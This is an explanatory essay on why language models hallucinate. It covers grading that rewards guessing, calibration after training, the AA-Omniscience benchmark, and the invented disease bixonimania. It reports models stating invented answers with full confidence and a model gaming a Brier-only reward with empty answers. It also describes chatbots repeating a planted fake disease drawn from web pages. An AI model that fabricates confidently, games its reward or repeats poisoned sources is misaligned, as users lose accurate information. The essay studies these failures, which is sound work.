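Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should answer at least 20% of the questions falsely. The errors fall mainly on these unseen birthdays, and the birthdays mentioned once serve only to estimate how many are unseen.

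The 20% is a rounded figure. The theorem behind it, with s for the share of one-off mentions and N for the number of birthday statements in the training text, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient algorithm produces a model with δ at zero and an error rate of roughly s at most, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

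Models that are badly suited to a task make errors even when the answers follow a pattern. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, a word that reaches the model as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text, although post-training removes some of them.

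### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays it hasn't seen, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unsure the model is, so developers who keep the highest-scoring version will tend to keep one that guesses.

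"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Language models do at least some of the grading in four of the ten benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct, which further raises the expected score from guessing.

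Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a model whose chance of being right is p, an answer is then worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 an error costs three points (the paper prints the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer.

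Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers in this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score better under some penalties and a bold one under others. They also want the penalties added to established benchmarks, arguing that a separate hallucination test would do little while all the other tests still rewarded guessing.

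### How far the argument reaches

The assumption that the training text is free of errors is unrealistic, but it strengthens the conclusion. If a model produces falsehoods after learning only from true statements, it will probably produce more after learning from the internet.

The restriction to base models matters much more. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the formula allows. If the source text always gives a date, all of that model's output lies above the threshold and none of the source text does, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate. The mathematics therefore explains why errors are present after pretraining, but the explanation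 of why they persist in finished products depends entirely on the argument about grading.

That argument is about incentives, and the evidence for it is the survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes. Benchmark scores aren't the same as training rewards, though developers who want high scores have a reason to make the two similar. Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "probably 3 July" the same point as "3 July", so this part of training gives the model no reason to hedge in the right places.

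### Wrong answers from known facts

A model can also have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because, when a prompt brings up two competing associations, the model tends to follow the one more frequent in its training text. Many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Short distances usually appear with walking in training text, and this association apparently outweighs the fact that the car has to get there too.

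The researchers tested the theory with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its lead may not mean much. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Across eight combinations of model and setting, the model had both facts right in 36% to 80% of its errors and both wrong in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included the scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations produced no errors.

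This is good evidence that missing knowledge doesn't account for all errors, but much weaker evidence that frequency causes the rest. Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the associations appear in the training text of commercial models. Their theorem assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of it doesn't shift the balance between them, which is close to assuming the result. Models also made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, contrary to the simplest version of the idea. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull toward the wrong answer comes from particular associations, such as a person's link with an award or a field, and not from fame in general.

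The theory adds to the account of Kalai and colleagues. Their general bound holds whatever causes the classifier's errors, and misleading associations are one such cause. The count of one-off birthdays concerns facts missing from the training text, which Hu and colleagues leave out of their study, along with abstention. Their questions force a choice, so a model that would otherwise abstain counts as wrong. The errors they found are also hard to detect. On the same questions, semantic entropy separated Llama-3.1-8B's wrong choices from its right ones with an AUROC of only 0.53, partly because the model often made the wrong choices with high confidence.

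### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. GPT-4 is long out of date, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in many more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families.

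Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the level of agreement as a measure of the model's confidence. The questions covered trivia, hard factual questions and two levels of mathematics. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained versions were not, and these were usually overconfident.

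Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pretraining objective. Suppose a base model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of the questions. Lowering that answer's probability on those questions would improve the model's text predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can improve its predictions. They assume that pretraining removes every easy gain of this kind, which is plausible but only partly proven.

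Reinforcement learning that rewards preferred or correct replies has no such correction built in. The base version of Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated, as was a version trained further on sample conversations with the same text-prediction objective. A third version, also trained on pairs of replies to favour the one raters preferred, was significantly miscalibrated.

Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, even in base models. To correct its probabilities, a model needs to estimate how often it will reach each answer before it starts writing, and it usually can't do this on a long mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it might have only a modest majority among the 50 samples. If 30 of the 50 gave the same answer, the model's confidence was 60%, well below its accuracy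 on such questions.

Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for the commercial systems of 2026.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

For reasoning models, developers commonly use a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which is the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, applied directly in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and subtracted the Brier penalty for it:

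$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating q = p, as with the Brier score alone, and choosing the answer with the highest p.

The reward for correctness has to stay in the formula. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. It was perfectly calibrated and 0% accurate. Replacing the Brier score with the log score can cause a similar collapse, even with the correctness reward in place. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. In a small guessing game, the model trained with the log score almost always gave such wrong answers,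 although it behaved normally on ordinary questions.

The main training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so that the model often had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECE) for stated confidence:

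| Model | Questions | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Six other sets | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Six other sets | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

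The new reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% under the right-or-wrong reward to 62.1%, and raised its AUROC there from 0.50 to 0.69. On the other datasets, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

In these figures, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration only slightly, although Damani and colleagues write that it does harm. The clearest case of damage is Qwen2.5-7B on the other sets, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, calibration improved for two of the three models because their accuracy rose towards the high confidence they stated anyway. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' result. A base model's repeated answers can be well calibrated while the percentages it states are nearly worthless, so ordinary training can do little further damage to those percentages.

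After training that graded answers only as right or wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was therefore close to its error rate. The ECE was 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where the model got 12% right, and 0.09 on common-sense questions, where it got 91% right. The second ECE was lower only because the model got more of those questions right. On both sets, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

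Most of the gain came from the reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty. The trained model normally wrote such an analysis before stating a confidence. Without it, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

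Calibration remains weakest on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, training with the Brier penalty reduced the ECE from 0.88 to 0.34, which is still very large, and the AUROC was only 0.60. One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The model rewarded only for correct answers named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and added that he was not well known in the field. The second reply is far less misleading, but 25% is still too high for what looks like an invented name. On the common-sense questions, the same model was underconfident, with 91% of its answers right and an ECE of 0.30. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

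Training on mathematics gave similar results. ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics but was still 0.25 on other subjects. A version first trained on sample analyses of uncertainty had an ECE of 0.18 on those other subjects, but its accuracy on them dropped to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

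These failures may be related to the earlier finding that models trained to predict their own accuracy rely on the consistency of their answers when the subject is new, but Damani and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest training longer on more varied questions.

They also tried a reward much like the stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. It gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The resulting ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, far worse than the 0.03 from the Brier penalty. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reward trained the model to abstain when unsure and the test prompt forbade abstaining. But such a reward trains a model only to judge whether an answer is more or less than 50% likely to be right, and a model that learns to skip hard questions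 may stop getting better at them.

Work in 2026 has mostly changed what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps Damani and colleagues' reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong target for stated uncertainty with one based on entropy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops stated confidence and trains the model so that its sampled answers agree when they are right but don't agree on the same mistake. This targets the errors that repeated sampling misses, at least on questions where the trainer has the right answer.

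## Tests that reward saying "I don't know"

In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which Damani and colleagues' models also did badly. o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for the newer model, which is a much better guide to how far to rely on them. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the example illustrates Kalai and colleagues' objection to ordinary grading.

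Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, has built a large benchmark that does subtract the wrong answers.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The test works like this:

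1. A program built on GPT-5 takes facts from authoritative and mostly recent sources and turns each into a question with one short, exact answer.
2. The program rewrites or discards questions that are ambiguous or that depend on one particular document. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?"
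3. Artificial Analysis tries the questions on models from many developers and uses the results to keep the set difficult.
4. The model under test answers from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt asks for just the answer, and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong.
5. An LLM judge marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

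In one question, the model has to give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, and "28.0" counts as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, that counts as not attempted.

With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the main score is

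$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Three invented models, each with 100 questions and no partial answers, show the difference:

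| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 47% |
| E | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25 | 25% | 27% |
| F | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 5% | 50% |

D is the most accurate model but trails E by 20 points on the index because it guesses at nearly everything it doesn't know. F has by far the lowest hallucination rate, although half of the answers it gives are wrong. F is a realistic example. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%.

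The hallucination rate can also rise over time without a model making more errors. Suppose E learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, so that it now has 60 right, 15 wrong and 25 declined. Its index rises from 25 to 45, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 25% to 37.5%, although it makes as many errors as before. A rising rate can therefore mean that a model guesses more, or only that it knows more answers and so declines fewer questions.

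The index avoids this problem, but it doesn't purely measure how well a model can tell its sound answers from its unsound ones. Extra knowledge also raises the score, and the score depends on how confident the model must be before it answers. The scoring matches the threshold scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold at 50%, except that the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty. A model that responded to the warning by answering only when it was at least 90% sure would lose expected points on every question where its confidence was between 50% and 90%.

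### The first results

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models at launch in November 2025. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above 0, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. It got about 49% of the questions wrong, so its index was roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and wrong on about 31%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so its index was about −6. Among the models with published weights, the larger ones were generally more accurate, but they weren't consistently better at declining to answer.

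Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This is true of the test's questions, which the company selected to be hard for models. Most of the models would have scored well above zero on easier questions, so a score of zero has no special meaning outside this test. Comparing the models is more useful, though the results vary by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

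### Where the rise came from

Scores rose quickly after that. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 soon after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, and on 1 November its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

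A model can raise its index by knowing more or by making fewer wrong guesses. For several models, the published figures are enough to distinguish these two causes, because the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the index. For Gemini 4 Carbon, an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy A of about 59%, from A − 0.11 × (100 − A) = 54. The shares of wrong answers and some other figures in the table come from this kind of arithmetic, and rounding can shift them by a point or two.

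| Date and version | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Mar 2026, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 90% |
| Mar 2026, v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 50% |
| Apr 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Sep 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
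| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

The two March rows are the clearest example of better abstention. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate than its predecessor but scored 17 points higher. The entire gain came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. The following month, the same page listed GPT-5.5 as more accurate than both, but its score was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

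Claude Fable 5.1's index on the original test was 38 points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, with 31 points coming from additional right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones. When it didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time, against 48% for the older model. Some of that increase could be the effect seen with model E, if the additional right answers were mainly to questions that the older model had declined. But a model with a rate that high hasn't learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, at least under this prompt.

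Gemini 4 Carbon outscores it on version 1.1 despite being about nine points less accurate. So the past year has seen both kinds of progress, in different models. But a low hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rank near the top of the index. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, 4%, but was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Higher accuracy may not mean that a model knows more. In March 2026, GPT-5 answered 28% of the questions correctly with minimal reasoning, 37% with low, 39% with medium and 41% with high. The stored knowledge was presumably the same in all four settings, so longer reasoning either helped the model recall facts or made it more willing to try an answer. Newer models tend to reason at length, which may explain some of their gain in accuracy.

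The judge that marks the answers has also changed. Artificial Analysis first used Gemini 2.5 Flash and later Gemini 3 Flash. In August 2026 it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Grok 4 and GPT-5 both went from 39% accuracy at launch to 41% in March, perhaps because the judge changed. Gaps of a point or two between models tested at different times therefore mean very little, but a change of judge can't account for a rise of 40 points.

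The change of version is more serious. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published with the original test, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns against comparing the two versions directly. A statement such as "the best score went from 4.8 to 54 in a year" combines a real improvement with a change of test.

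### How the penalty picks the winner

Any test of this kind needs a price for a wrong answer, and the price can decide who comes first. Jackson and colleagues mention half a point as a possible future penalty, which would put a model that answers everything and is right half the time well above one that declines everything. Applied to the November figures, different penalties give these scores:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
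|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 clearly outscores Gemini 4 Carbon. With a half-point penalty the two are level, given the rounding, and with a three-point penalty, which fits a 75% confidence threshold, Fable 5.1 scores close to zero. The models might answer differently if the prompt told them about a heavier penalty. Someone collecting ideas that they will check anyway may reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon is a much better choice for someone who wants a drug's maximum dose from a system that can't look it up. The one-point penalty is right for users for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but there is no reason to think that most users are like that.

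Artificial Analysis uses yet another weighting in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations by which it ranks models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience carries 10% of the weight and a low hallucination rate carries 5%, so a model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for hallucination rate. Scoring the two separately also means that a model can learn an answer without raising its overall score. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 68 correctly and 22 wrongly, with 10 other responses. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it now declines, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31.

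Those 5 points also seem to be the only part of the overall index that rewards an honest "I don't know". In AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with a 15% weight, the model can abandon a task that is truly impossible, but the prompt includes an instruction not to do this "to escape difficulty". The instruction is sensible for office work, and it shows why Kalai and colleagues' proposal is harder to apply outside question-and-answer tests: a half-finished spreadsheet may still be useful, unlike a made-up court case.

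### Two hundred species that don't exist

Another way to test this is to ask about things nobody could know. Researchers at a German centre for infection research asked 57 language models about 200 two-part species names they had made up. According to Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation*, the strongest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most one of the 200 names (0.5%). The weakest did so for about 130 (65%).

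Judging by this test, the best models have more or less solved the problem, but on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 still gives a wrong answer to roughly seven in ten of the questions it fails to get right. The tests may not cover the same systems, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. The difference in their questions is a plausible explanation. An invented species name is entirely unfamiliar, whereas an AA-Omniscience question names a real court, mineral or software library and asks for one detail about it. Lindsey and colleagues found that familiar names could switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. If other models work similarly, they should do well on invented names and much worse on obscure facts about real things, which is the pattern here.

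Weak models fail even on invented names, much as Mason and Anand's small models did.

The scoring again affects the result. A refusal earns three points, a claim of limited knowledge two, a claim of intermediate knowledge one, and a claim of extensive knowledge none. The final score is the average over all the names. Since there is nothing to know about any of these species, a model that claimed limited knowledge of all 200 would be wrong every time but still score 2 out of 3. When the researchers counted such claims as partial hallucinations, the lowest hallucination rate among the models rose from 0% to about 0.5%, and the highest from 65% to about 92%.

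Another weakness is that every name is false, so a model that replied "I don't know" to any species, even the house cat, would get a perfect score. The test can therefore detect a model making things up, but not whether it can separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Mixing in real species, some famous and some obscure, would fix this. AA-Omniscience does better because all of its questions have answers, so a model that refuses unnecessarily loses a point it could have earned.

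### What these tests leave out

A test that counts abstentions records only whether the model answered, not how much doubt it expressed. One example in AA-Omniscience's instructions to the judge asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in epistemology, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply says that the model doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the judge has to mark this as not attempted. That reply would be useful to a reader, since it narrows the search to two people and admits doubt. In another example, a model names version 1.5 of a software package where the expected answer is 1.5.0. The instructions describe this reply as correct but incomplete and require the judge to mark it incorrect, so it counts as a hallucination, as a completely invented answer would.

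Asking for a confidence value with every answer would keep more of this information. The official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam already asks for a confidence score along with an explanation and an answer, so the expected calibration error can be calculated. Artificial Analysis uses this prompt for HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam, but it reports only accuracy, overall and for the reasoning and knowledge halves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain about this waste. Even if it reported calibration error, a fall on such a hard exam might reflect only higher accuracy, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B.

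Published questions can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will appear both knowledgeable and well aware of its limits. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of the original questions, and the company removed those from version 1.1. It also compared scores on the newly published questions with scores on the private ones. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991, and scores on the published questions were 0.2 points lower on average, whereas memorisation would have raised them. But the company made this comparison when it released version 1.1 in October 2026, so models had had little time to train on the new public questions. The result is more useful as a baseline for detecting later leaks than as proof that there won't be any.

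Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English and that many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote the questions, which could favour OpenAI's models in ways that are hard to detect.

The biggest gap between the test and real use is that the test is closed-book, while many of the systems people use can search the web. Artificial Analysis argues that stored knowledge matters even with search, because a model has to know what to search for. A model that reads "MCP" in a question about AI tools and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will find the wrong pages. Abstention may matter as well, because a model that can detect a gap in its knowledge can search to fill it, while an overconfident one will answer from memory. Jackson and colleagues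 suggest on these grounds that cautious models with modest knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with search tools. This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test it, and a model that is good at declining could still be poor at deciding when to search.

Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, is closer to real use. The model writes a legal document from a file of source material, and three LLM judges check it against those sources. If the document contains one material hallucination, the model loses all credit for the task. This penalty is far harsher than the one point deducted for an error in AA-Omniscience, and it probably better reflects the harm an error could do in a document that a lawyer might file in court.

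## How models judge the reliability of sources

The Harvey LAB-AA test is based on the assumption that its source material is sound, but outside a test, some sources are false. A model can give the user false information without inventing anything if it accurately repeats a false source.

A false document can affect a model's answer either because a developer included it in the training text or because search software fetched it while the model was answering.

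### From a web page into training text

Suppose someone posts a page about a disease that doesn't exist. Something could stop it at each of these steps:

1. A website publishes the page. A medical journal should catch it in peer review, a preprint server (where researchers post papers before review) makes lighter checks, and a personal blog makes none.
2. A crawler copies it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, has copied pages from across the web since 2007, and its archive is a major source of training text.
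3. The developer cleans the collection, usually by removing spam, duplicates and garbled text. These filters respond mostly to how a page is written, so a well-written falsehood tends to pass.
4. The model learns from the text in pretraining.
5. Post-training may teach the model to doubt or withhold some kinds of claim.

Most of the provenance disappears at step 4. If the developer keeps a page's author, date and address at all, they are only a few tokens, and nothing ties them firmly to the claims further down. Training on the page slightly changes billions of model parameters, which every other page also changes. The vast amount of sound text about diabetes can counteract a false statement about it, but there is no such text to counteract a false statement about a newly coined word, and the model has no record of where the word came from.

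### From a search into the model's input

Retrieval preserves more. The software knows each page's address and can pass it to the model along with the text. But it first has to pick a handful of pages from a very large number, and it does this largely by relevance. A common method turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, that represent their meaning, and computes

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

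The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The formula doesn't take into account whether the passage is true. A page whose title nearly matches the user's question will score well no matter who wrote it. Web search engines add other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, but these help only if a better page exists.

The model is the last check on sources, since it reads the pages the search software chose and could notice that one is a personal blog or contradicts the rest. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested this by giving models real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific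 references or a neutral tone. When a model like this is combined with search software, relevance counts twice, first when the software chooses the pages and again when the model decides between them. The models tested are now out of date, so the result describes the problem better than it measures current systems.

### The invented disease bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, found that few of her students knew where language models get their information. To trace how information reaches the models, she and her team invented an eye disease, bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she attributed the work to a fake researcher at a fake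 university because she expected AI systems to rank academic sources highly. She also consulted doctors and patients about how to prevent the experiment from causing harm.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Nature's full account from April 2026, the team released two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. The lead author's surname and first name together translate as "lying loser", and at least one of the preprints contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

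The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May 2024. Its abstract reads like an ordinary report of a randomised trial, with fifty participants, four weeks of exposure and a significant rise in pigmentation. A specialist would notice that it gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red, and that it mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types numbered I to VI. A reader or program that looked only at the abstract would have missed the plain admissions of fabrication in later sections. The methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", and the funding section credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

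The preprint also gives false corroboration for bixonimania by citing two papers from 2023 with the name in their titles, although the name first appeared in a blog post in March 2024.

Chatbots soon began describing bixonimania as a real disease. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some users had asked about bixonimania directly, while others had asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light without using the name.

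The chatbots presumably found the pages behind these first answers by searching the web, although the story is usually told as a warning about training data. At the end of April the name was less than seven weeks old, so developers would hardly have had time to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it. Later models may well have learned the name in training too.

Osmanovic Thunström also described the symptoms to the chatbots without naming the disease. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They moved on to hyperpigmentation, and finally to bixonimania, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. This is a much milder failure than calling the disease real when asked about it by name, because the chatbots suggested established diagnoses before the invented one.

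People also accepted bixonimania as a real disease. In November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited a source for it. This claim fitted the study's own results, in which patients with mild pigmentation averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe pigmentation averaged 6.6. None of the study's measurements depended on the claim, which may be why neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it.

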